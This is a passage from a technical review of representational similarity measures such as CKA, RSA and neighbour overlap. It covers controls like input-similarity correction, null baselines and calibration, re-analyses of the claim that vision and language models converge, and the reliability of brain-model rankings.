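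Anyone comparing two networks also has to decide whether to randomise one or both. Comparing trained network A with randomised versions of B tests whether training brought B closer to A. Randomising both measures how similar two untrained networks are, which isn't necessarily a lower limit. In the example with 20 images, the randomised pair scored higher than the trained pair. Both randomised networks mostly copied the geometry of the pixels, while training moves a network away from that geometry. A trained pair can therefore share learned features and still score below an untrained pair.

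### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues propose to remove the inputs' contribution before comparing the networks. Let K⁰ be the table of inner products between the raw inputs, and K the corresponding table for a layer. They find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits K and subtract it:

dK = K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

They do the same for the other network, then compute CKA from the two remaining tables. For RSA, they subtract the inputs' squared distances in the same way and compute a rank correlation.

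For random linear layers, each layer's table is a multiple of K⁰ plus its own error, so the subtraction leaves only the two unrelated errors, as intended. In the demonstration with 20 images, the correction lowered the CKA of the randomised pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher.

The remaining 0.43 may be mostly chance. Subtraction can give a table negative eigenvalues, which a table of inner products can't have, so Cui and colleagues set them to zero before computing CKA. Corrected RSA skips this step. Zeroing them makes the diagonal positive on average and brings back the chance inflation described earlier. If the errors resemble symmetric random noise, about half of the eigenvalues remain nonzero, and the effective dimension is roughly 0.36(n − 1). Two unrelated tables would then have an average CKA of about 0.36, so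 corrected CKA needs its own null baseline.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared one ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They expected the early blocks to be similar, because both kinds of network need features such as edges. They counted a pair as detected if its score was above the 95% range for 50 pairs of randomised networks. They randomised the weights in two ways, either using very large random noise or shuffling the trained weights within each layer. The table gives the share of pairs detected with each method in the first five of eight blocks.

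| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With noise, the correction raised the average detection rate over all eight blocks from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. Detection also depended heavily on the choice of null networks. In block 3, ordinary CKA detected none of the pairs with one kind of randomisation and all of them with the other. A study that compares networks with "random networks" should therefore describe exactly how it produced them. All 50 pairs include the same ImageNet network, so the percentages are weak evidence of how another ImageNet network would do.

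The correction assumes that a layer's similarity table depends linearly on the input similarity, K⁰. Random nonlinear networks can share the same nonlinear dependence on K⁰, and subtracting a linear fit doesn't remove it. However, Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of the input similarity hardly improved the fit for a trained ResNet-18, most clearly in its early layers.

Subtraction can also remove too much. If two networks both learned to preserve some aspect of the pixels because the task requires it, subtraction removes that agreement too. The method also needs a meaningful measure of similarity between raw inputs. Pixels provide a crude one, but it's less clear what to use for sentences. When one network receives images and the other receives captions, no single table of input similarities applies to both.

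### Recovering a known architecture

Another way to check a similarity score is to apply it to networks whose differences are known. Neuroscience researchers often treat a network that matches brain recordings well as evidence about how the brain is built. Han and colleagues tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with an artificial network and checking whether the scores would identify its architecture among six candidates. The candidates were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. For five of them, the target and the matching candidate were trained from different seeds. The two MLP-Mixers had identical weights, which made that architecture easier to recognise.

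The first score was linear regression, which predicts each unit of the target from a layer of the candidate. The candidate with the target's architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The recurrent CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, so a neuroscientist with these results would have inferred connections that don't exist.

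CKA ranked the right architecture first for the targets Han and colleagues tested, although some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. The margin grew when they used all of the target's units instead of a sample of 3,000.

The type of image also affected how clearly the right candidate stood out, which Han and colleagues measured by dividing the difference between its score and the wrong candidates' average score by the sum of the two. The right candidate stood out less with images of texture and noise than with photographs or synthetic objects, so they suggest using more natural stimuli. However, they had only 135 images of texture and noise, compared with about 3,000 each of photographs and synthetic objects, and ordinary CKA has a higher baseline with fewer images. For isotropic noise with 3,000 units per layer, the baseline is 0.50 with 3,000 images and 0.96 with 135. Some of the difference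 may therefore come from the number of images.

Researchers usually care about a general design principle rather than an exact architecture. Han and colleagues therefore excluded each target's own architecture and compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. The two classes' CKA scores did not differ significantly for one layer of VGG13, seven of ResNet34 and seven of the transformer ViT-L/16. Scores varied so much within each class that someone who tested only one network of each kind could easily have picked the wrong class.

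### Separating trained from untrained networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested whether scores reflect training. They compared 19 vision models, including untrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet and two transformers, on 20 image datasets. For each score, they calculated

d′ = (average for trained pairs − average for mixed pairs) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

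A mixed pair has one trained and one untrained network. The variances within the two groups of pairs are σ₁² and σ₂². A d′ of 2 means the two groups' averages are two standard deviations apart.

Procrustes distance had an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear regression. Regression probably does badly because it is too flexible. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well. CCA may also have been at a disadvantage because two of the datasets contain only 160 images, while AlexNet's second-to-last layer has 4,096 units. As explained earlier, when there are fewer images than units, CCA gives the same score for any data unless one first reduces the number of dimensions.

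The best score for distinguishing networks in one way can be mediocre for distinguishing them in another. A score based on soft matching of individual units was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. Bo and colleagues prefer scores that track similarity in behaviour. They measured this similarity by training a linear classifier on each network's activations and comparing the classifiers' predictions and errors. Across pairs of models, the correlation with behavioural similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for regression and 0.22 for CCA.

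Trained and untrained networks differ greatly, so separating them is an easy test. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine subtler differences, such as small changes in architecture or initialization. Their d′ also leaves out pairs of untrained networks, where shared inputs are most misleading.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest set of tests with known answers. It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of the tests use the networks' predictions as the standard, an approach that Ding and colleagues introduced on a smaller scale. The other four rely on how the researchers trained the networks or on the order of the networks' layers.

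| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Networks with more similar accuracy have more similar representations |
| Predictions | Networks with more similar individual predictions have more similar representations |
| Random labels | Networks trained with the same share of random labels are more alike than others |
| Shortcuts | Networks trained with equally reliable shortcuts, artificial features that give away the label, are more alike than others |
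| Augmentation | Networks trained with equally altered inputs are more alike than others |
| Layers | Nearby layers of a network are more alike than distant ones |

No measure did best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision was the Jaccard similarity of neighbours, a variant of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both networks.

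The same test can give very different results in different domains. In the shortcut test, CKA separated the groups perfectly for a ResNet18 and for a graph network, scoring 1.00, but it scored 0.38 for BERT. Ranking the pairs at random would score about 0.44 with two groups of five networks, and less with more groups. A successful test on image networks is therefore weak evidence that CKA would detect a similar difference between language models.

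Nearly every measure did poorly on the accuracy test. In the same three examples, the correlation between CKA and similarity in accuracy was 0.27 for the graph network, −0.06 for BERT and 0.36 for ResNet18. The networks in this test differed only in their seeds, so there may have been little difference in accuracy to detect.

Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test, and only compared networks trained on the same type of data. We therefore can't use the benchmark to choose a measure for comparing image networks with text networks, or for comparing middle layers.

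### Inferring the origin of an unfamiliar pair

These tests check whether the score reflects a known difference between networks. Inferring an unknown difference from the score also requires knowing how common each possible explanation is. Suppose a score exceeds a threshold for 90% of pairs that learned the same shortcut and 10% of pairs that didn't. If half of all pairs share the shortcut, a pair scoring above the threshold has a 90% chance of sharing it. If only one pair in twenty shares it, the chance is 32%.

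The architecture tests have a related limitation. The first experiment by Han and colleagues always included the correct architecture among its six candidates. A brain or an undocumented model may resemble none of the candidates, but one of them will still score highest.

A threshold from one benchmark doesn't automatically apply to another pair of networks, since scores depend on the stimuli, network widths and training settings. It would be more convincing to train new networks that match the unfamiliar pair in these respects, some with the suspected common feature and some without, and see which group the pair's score fits. This is rarely possible for large models whose training data are secret.

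Knowing how networks were made does not establish how they work, because networks made in the same way can work differently. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their networks behaved as intended, for example by relying on the shortcut, but point out that networks with identical behaviour can still differ internally. Grouping networks correctly by their training labels therefore does not show that a score can recognise a shared algorithm. Testing that would require networks whose algorithms are known independently of the score.

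## Re-analyses of the claim that vision and language models converge

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as networks trained on different kinds of data become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Several groups have repeated the comparison behind this hypothesis with added controls, mostly on the same images and models, so readers can see what each control changes.

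The hypothesis that vision and language models converge can mean that their representations are related at all, that more capable models are more similar, or that all models are approaching one representation. Supporting the last reading requires a ceiling for comparison, such as the agreement between two vision models.

### The original measurement

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images through a vision model and the images' captions through a language model. The images and captions came from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia. In each layer of the vision model, they recorded the class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image. In each layer of the language model, they averaged the activations over the caption's tokens. They computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest score. This score rose with how well the language model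 predicted text.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2-base and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B on these stimuli. On average, the two models share 1.35 of each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

In the previous section, two vision networks could look similar because both preserved the geometry of the pixels. Comparing a vision network with a language model avoids this problem because the language model reads captions and never receives the pixels.

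The most dramatic result of the later re-analyses is that the CKA trend disappeared, but CKA played only a minor part in the original argument. As Koepke and colleagues point out, Huh and colleagues found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA and proposed neighbour overlap instead.

### 204 model pairs after calibration

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with 17 vision models from five families. For each of the 204 pairs, they took the highest score in the layer grid and calibrated it against the highest scores of shuffled grids.

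All 204 pairs were significantly similar at the 0.05 level by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Most p-values were about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Six of the 17 vision models are versions of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, so their similarity to language models is expected. Pairs with the other 11 vision models, which include models trained on images alone, were also significant.

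To measure growth, Gröger and colleagues correlated each score with the language models' ability ranking across all pairs.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a distance-based (RBF) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
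| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs they place near each other but not on global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They find a similar contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap when they compare video models with language models.

The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, but its precision is hard to estimate. It is based on 204 points but only 12 different values of ability, because each language model appears in 17 pairs. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.45 among 12 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.81. Treating the 204 pairs as independent would give an interval from 0.33 to 0.55. Even 12 overstates the number of independent models, since models in one family share much of their training. The fall from 0.86 to 0.45 is better established than either value,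 because both correlations come from the same models.

The result also depends on which vision models are used. Gröger and colleagues report linear CKA, under its older name, the RV coefficient, for the four DINOv2 models alone. For these models, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

The neighbour-overlap trend survived calibration, but this is less impressive than it looks. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level for every pair of layers, and searching the grid adds only a few thousandths. Calibration therefore rescales all the scores in nearly the same way, so their correlation with ability could hardly change. The result confirms that width didn't create the trend, but calibration would also have preserved a trend with some other artificial cause.

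### How the choice of layers affects the trend

Shi and colleagues argued that the CKA trend disappeared because the calibration was applied to the highest CKA in the grid. The layers with the highest effective dimension tend to set the threshold, and they needn't be the layers that match best. Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models. For each of the 17 vision models, they computed the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA in the grid, then averaged the 17 correlations.

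| Family | Number of sizes | Trend, raw | Trend, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The reversal in LLaMA-1 is striking but rests on three language models. Three models have only six possible orders, so the exact p-value of any trend in this family is at least 1/6, as Shi and colleagues note. The 17 vision models don't add 17 independent confirmations, because they are all compared with the same three language models. Size, depth and width also increase together in these families, so it is impossible to attribute a trend to any one of them.

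The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for any single trend. For three of the families, Shi and colleagues forecast the thresholds from each model's own activations before they compared any of the new models. Using these forecasts and the raw scores, they could predict which of two Pythia models would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct. They could do the same for 30 of the 34 comparisons that involved the largest OpenLLaMA model, and all 30 predictions were correct. They had wrongly predicted that Pythia would also lose part of its trend. It kept the trend because its raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of size, while its threshold grew by only 0.0063.

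They also fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network. With these fixed layers, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign at both depths in all four families. So the calibrated maximum can't establish that global convergence is absent, though the fixed-layer results don't establish that it is present either, because the best match can move to another depth as models grow.

Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum changed the LLaMA-1 trend to −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would keep its sign.

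The trends also depend on whether extreme activations are clipped. Huh and colleagues clip them before scaling each vector to length 1. One reason to clip is that a few enormous activations can otherwise dominate every distance. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, once the average shuffled score was subtracted. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so the trend reversed even for neighbour overlap, which passes calibration easily.

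### The conflict over debiased CKA

Debiased CKA should behave like neighbour overlap under calibration, because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues found that it does, with the trend of debiased CKA changing by 0.06 or less in each of their four families. But in Gröger and colleagues' analysis, the correlation of debiased CKA with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01, the largest fall of any score.

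Gröger and colleagues summarize the trend with one ordinary correlation pooled across all families and vision models, while Shi and colleagues compute rank correlations within each family and average them. This can explain why their raw trends differ, but not why calibration removes one of them.

It is strange that calibration cancels a correlation of 0.65, because the thresholds should vary too little to do so. With 1,024 stimuli, chance values of debiased CKA have a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the threshold for the maximum of a large grid should be around 0.005. Even in the extreme case where all layers vary along a single direction, the threshold should stay below about 0.02. To cancel the correlation, the thresholds must rise with ability by as much as the scores do. If the thresholds all lie between 0 and 0.02, this is possible only if the scores of the 204 pairs have a standard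 deviation of at most about 0.015. That is implausibly little variation for a collection that includes both CLIP, which learned from captions, and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images.

Calibration also sets every score below the threshold to zero, which could flatten a trend, but only if many pairs were not significant. Alternatively, the thresholds may have come from ordinary CKA, whose chance level varies much more. Publishing the 204 thresholds next to the scores would settle this. Until then, the −0.01 is weak evidence against global convergence, and Shi and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with the mathematics.

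### Larger galleries

With 1,024 stimuli, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very similar to the query. The closest neighbour of a photograph of a particular car might be some other vehicle because the set contains nothing better. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, called galleries, of a million pairs from WIT or 15 million from LAION, a dataset collected from the web.

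The overlap between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The chance level also fell, so the ratio of overlap to chance did not show the same decline.

| Gallery | k | Overlap | Chance level | Overlap divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
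| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

Koepke and colleagues report a ratio of overlap to chance of about 800 for the largest gallery, but their overlap of 0.008 implies a ratio of 12,000. Dividing 0.008 by the chance level for a gallery of one million gives 800.

The ratio's highest possible value grows with the size of the gallery, so the ratio can't measure how similar the models are. With k = 10, perfect agreement gives a ratio of 102 in the small gallery and 1.5 million in the large one. The ratio does show that the two models are still related at this resolution, but they share only about one neighbour for every 12 queries. Some of these matches are near-duplicate images that the researchers' filter missed, so the true overlap is probably lower.

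A low overlap could mean that the test is too hard for any two networks. Koepke and colleagues therefore ran the same test on pairs of networks trained on the same type of data, comparing OpenLLaMA-3B with its 13B version and DINOv2 with the vision half of CLIP. In the galleries of one million and 15 million, these overlaps were between 0.35 and 0.62. The OpenLLaMA overlap is a generous ceiling because the two models come from one family. The overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP is a fairer ceiling because they had different training objectives and data. The vision–language overlap of 0.008 is only 1% to 2% of these ceilings.

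Moving to 15 million images also changed their source from Wikipedia to the open web. Shi and colleagues avoided such a change in the experiment on neighbour overlap mentioned earlier by drawing nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images from one dataset, COCO. The median overlap of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 in the smallest set to 0.0085 in the largest. Each doubling of the set reduced their overlap by about a third, compared with 14% for pairs of vision models. The overlap also fell for all 15 pairs in a second experiment with sentence encoders, language models trained to represent whole sentences. Many of the pairs share models, but it is hard to see how that could make the overlap fall in every pair.

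The two groups interpret this result differently. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to a change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the set grows. When they kept k at a fixed share of the set, the overlap stayed nearly constant. Koepke and colleagues also found a stable overlap when k was 1% of the gallery, but they emphasize that two representations can't be the same if they agree only at that resolution. These findings don't conflict much, because a larger gallery with a fixed k tests similarity at a finer scale, where two vision models still largely agree but vision and language models differ.

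This affects how to read the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the ten neighbours that Gröger and colleagues call local are the nearest 1% of a small set, and Koepke and colleagues regard structure at that scale as coarse.

Part of the fall may be due to the captions rather than the models. Thousands of captions in a gallery of 15 million might fit an image about equally well, and tiny differences would then determine which ten come first. Koepke and colleagues showed a related problem using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image. Adding captions lowered the overlap, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. The standard score therefore can't distinguish disagreement between models from a difference in how densely images and captions fill their representation spaces.

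### Growth with ability, tested again

In a gallery of 1,024 stimuli, stronger language models shared more nearest neighbours with DINOv2, as Huh and colleagues had found. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend disappeared with a million stimuli and k = 10, but returned when they raised k to 1% of the gallery, or about 10,000 neighbours. More capable language models seem to agree better with vision models about broad categories, but not about which images are most alike.

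Koepke and colleagues then tested whether the original trend predicts results for newer models. They evaluated 55 language models on the original 1,024 stimuli, fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used, and tested it on models that outscored the strongest of these on at least one benchmark. They measured the line's accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the new models' average, and negative for worse ones. R² was 0.49 when ability was measured by text prediction and 0.30 when it was measured by HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge. On four benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, it was between −1.75 and −0.58.

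In these four cases, the overlap of newer models was flatter than the line predicted. A negative R² doesn't necessarily mean that the line was far off, however. If the new models all have similar overlaps, their average is hard to beat, and a line that is slightly too high for all of them gets a strongly negative score. The vision model may also limit the overlap, since a language model can't match visual distinctions that DINOv2 doesn't make. The flattening appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, so the vision model's size is an unlikely cause, but its training method is still a possible one.

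This analysis compares each language model with a fixed vision model only once, but the 55 models include several from the same families.

### Links without distances

CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole set of stimuli, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by adding a score that is global but ignores distances.

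Their score is the share of links that the minimum spanning trees of the two networks have in common. A spanning tree joins all n stimuli with n − 1 links, so even stimuli in distant clusters are connected through the tree. The minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length.

After calibration, all 204 vision–language pairs were significant on this score, and the score generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. Across the pairs, tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968.

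Shi and colleagues attribute this close agreement to the fact that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. The tree must connect each stimulus to the others, and the shortest link that does so is the one to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these links made up about 84% to 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as the overlap between single nearest neighbours.

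The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, are the ones that could reveal global structure. Their overlap exceeded chance in 93% of pairs at mid depth and in all pairs at the last layer, so the models share more than nearest neighbours. It is unclear whether this similarity grows with model size. The trend for BLOOMZ at the last layer was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23.

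To add distances, You and colleagues first divided each network's distances by their 90th percentile, to put them on a common scale. They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well its two lengths agree:

weight = exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ)

A smaller τ requires closer agreement. The last two columns of the table give the average score as a share of the score without weights.

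| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At τ = 0.01, a link counts for little unless its lengths agree to within about 1%, so the fall to 5% or 6% need not mean a large disagreement. Two training runs of one network with different seeds might also fail this test, so it needs a baseline from such pairs. The result for τ = 1 implies that lengths differ by very roughly 15% to 20% on shared links, which is not a large difference.

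To test whether agreement on distances also grows with model size, You et al. computed rank correlations between size and score within each family. For language models, the average correlation for neighbour overlap was 0.91 without distances, 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.0001. For tree overlap, the corresponding averages were 0.77, 0.39 and 0.13.

The researchers do not treat comparisons that share models as independent. Their test relabels the sizes within each family and applies the same relabelling to every comparison in which a model appears. The three language families have five, three and four members, so there are 5! × 3! × 4! = 17,280 possible relabellings, and the researchers computed them all. The weakening between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001 had p-values of about 0.016 for neighbours and 0.015 for trees. For vision models, the p-values were 0.0096 and 0.000016. This is the most careful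 treatment of shared models in any of these re-analyses, but it supports conclusions only about the eight families tested.

A noisier score could also weaken the correlations. DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B, for example, would be expected to share about 75 of the 1,023 tree links. At τ = 0.0001, the total weight of these links would be around 0.2, so the score could depend on a single link whose length is nearly the same in both models. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the correlations had already fallen at τ = 0.1, where many links still count.

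Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models put distances in the same order and differ only in spacing, much as Gröger and colleagues suggest for neighbouring points. Across whole representations, they fitted a curve that could stretch one model's distances in any way that preserved their order. The curve explained a median of only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight line explained. The models therefore differ in which of two distances is larger, as well as in how much larger it is.

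### Categories and individual images

If the shared structure is coarse, it should be easiest to find in the arrangement of categories. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, whose images have class labels. They compared DINOv2-base with 12 language models that read captions of up to 500 words, and expressed each score as a share of the agreement between vision models.

| Comparison | Vision–language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
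|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% |
| RSA within single classes | 77–85% |

CKA is high because a few directions dominate it. When the researchers reduced each representation to its three strongest directions, RSA between vision and language models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Agreement between vision models didn't fall this way. Longer captions raised the vision–language scores only up to 100 to 250 words, so short captions can't be the only obstacle to higher scores.

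Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share categories but arrange the images within them differently. The table only partly supports this. Agreement within classes is about as close to its ceiling as agreement between class averages is. The low score comes from comparing all individual images, most of which belong to different classes. Averaging over a class removes the peculiarities of single images, and in the experiments by Mehrer and colleagues described earlier, it raised agreement even between retrained copies of one vision network. Some of the contrast between coarse and fine agreement is therefore not specific to vision and language.

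*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) tests whether the shared structure is strong enough to match images with captions without seeing any correct pairs. The team includes Phillip Isola, who helped propose the original hypothesis. Their method groups the images and the captions into 30 clusters each and finds the pairing of clusters with the highest CKA. It then refines the match by alternating between pairing individual images with captions and rotating one representation onto the other.

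They measured success by the share of candidates that lie closer than the correct match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average over 21 vision–language pairs was 0.154, which would rank the correct caption about 154th among a thousand. With CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, fewer than one wrong caption in a thousand would lie closer than the correct one on average. The method still reached 0.236 when the images and captions came from different datasets, so it doesn't depend on hidden pairs in the training data.

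Schnaus and colleagues report that coarse clusters agree more consistently across models than local neighbourhoods do. This fits the results from larger galleries and is hard to reconcile with purely local convergence. Across 84 combinations of models and datasets, CKA explained 73% of the variance in matching success, compared with 40% for neighbour overlap. The comparison favours CKA somewhat, because the matching method maximizes CKA between clusters. The 84 combinations also come from only ten models. The researchers computed confidence bands for their fitted lines with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related results instead of single points.

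Their study offers little support for the claim that vision and language models converge as they get bigger. They saw no strong tendency for bigger models to be easier to match, though they tested too few models to rule one out.

### Claims, controls and outcomes

| Claim | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models are related | Shuffled pairing of images and captions, with the layer search repeated | All 204 pairs significant for CKA and neighbour overlap |
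| CKA grows with language-model ability | Calibrated maximum over layers | Correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.45 |
| CKA grows with language-model size | Layers fixed in advance | Calibrated trend keeps its sign in four families |
| Debiased CKA grows with ability or size | Calibrated maximum over layers | Disputed: 0.65 to −0.01 in one analysis, changes of at most 0.06 in another |
| Neighbour overlap grows with ability | Calibrated maximum over layers | Correlation stays near 0.85, as the constant chance level implies |
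| Neighbour overlap grows with ability | Gallery of one million | Trend disappears at k = 10 and returns when k is 1% of the gallery |
| Neighbour overlap grows with ability | Newer language models | Trend continues in part on two language benchmarks, but not on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge |
| Neighbour overlap grows with size | No clipping of extreme activations | BLOOMZ trend in the middle layer changes from 0.84 to −0.92 |
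| Models share fine neighbourhoods | Gallery of 15 million, with pairs of the same data type as a ceiling | Overlap of 0.008, against 0.35 to 0.62 for the ceiling |
| Shared links extend to global structure | Nearest-neighbour links separated from the rest of the spanning tree | Other links agree beyond chance in most pairs, but their growth with size is unresolved |
| Agreement on distances grows with size | Weights for equal link lengths, with sizes relabelled within families | Trend weakens as the required agreement becomes stricter |

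## Other published claims and how often the controls are reported

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on representational similarity report training seeds, null baselines or confidence intervals. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers the measures and their properties, not how carefully researchers use them. So we can't say what share of published claims would still hold if these controls were applied. The available evidence consists of a few counts from machine learning in general and re-analyses of particular claims.

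### Surveys of practice

The nearest counts mostly concern claims about performance, such as one model being more accurate than another.

- *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) reports a text search of all 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. About 180 had a section on experiments or evaluation. The phrase "confidence interval" appeared in 11 papers, and terms for hypothesis tests appeared in 11 others.
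- *NIPS* (2018) is a review of 121 papers from another leading conference. About 30% reported confidence intervals, and 3% made a formal statistical comparison between models.
- *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examines 85 papers on language processing that used random seeds for neural networks. In 48 of them the use was risky, and 24 of those relied on a single fixed seed. In most years, risky uses were about as common as safe ones.

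A text search misses papers that give error bars under another name, and it counts papers that mention a test without running one. All three counts are at least four years old, so practice may have improved since. But similarity scores need more controls than accuracy does, because readers usually know the chance level of a ten-way classifier, while the chance level of CKA has to be calculated.

Corrections for searching across layers were probably the rarest control. Gröger and colleagues write that no study of representational similarity had used max-statistic tests before theirs. Leaving out the correction matters mainly in studies with few stimuli.

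Treating pairs of networks as independent is a more serious problem. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports 95% intervals from resampling pairs and from resampling models, and the second kind are two to three times wider. In one control condition, resampling pairs gave an interval of −162 to −137, while resampling models gave −185 to −116. The paper uses the wider intervals throughout.

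### Rankings of brain models

Neuroscientists often rank networks by how well they match brain recordings, and treat the highest-ranked network as the best model of the brain. Several papers question this. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, an opinion paper, starts from a case in which the most predictive networks were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on data from Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. They tested which visual features drive predictions for a late stage of visual processing, and concluded that predictive accuracy at that stage is not a good measure of alignment. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment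 Metrics?* reports that models' neural and behavioural scores on Brain-Score correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively.

The ranking also depends on the similarity score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites Soni and colleagues (2024), who found that different scores gave inconsistent rankings. Anyone claiming that one network is more brain-like than another therefore needs to name the score, and the claim is more convincing if it holds for several scores.

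Höfling and colleagues tested whether a single score can separate the best models. They compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched three-second videos. For each brain region, they chose each model's best layer using 1,000 videos and scored that layer on 102 others. They called a model effectively equivalent to the top-scoring model if its average score fell within the top model's 95% bootstrap interval.

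Most regions had several such models. The top group included V-JEPA 2 (trained on video), CLIP (trained on captioned images) and a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. These models differ in training data, objective and architecture, so a high rank is weak evidence of which feature makes a network resemble the brain. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, a ceiling effect that did not appear with RSA.

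The rule for equivalence has two weaknesses with opposite effects. The bootstrap resamples people but not videos, so the intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about new videos. All models are also compared with the same ten people, and the models' scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person. An interval for the difference between two models could therefore show a difference between some models that the rule treats as equivalent.

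Höfling and colleagues also propose a stricter criterion, that a model of one brain region should be as similar to each other region as that region is. These patterns of similarity were very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with equivalent scores had sharply different patterns.

### Trained and untrained models of visual cortex

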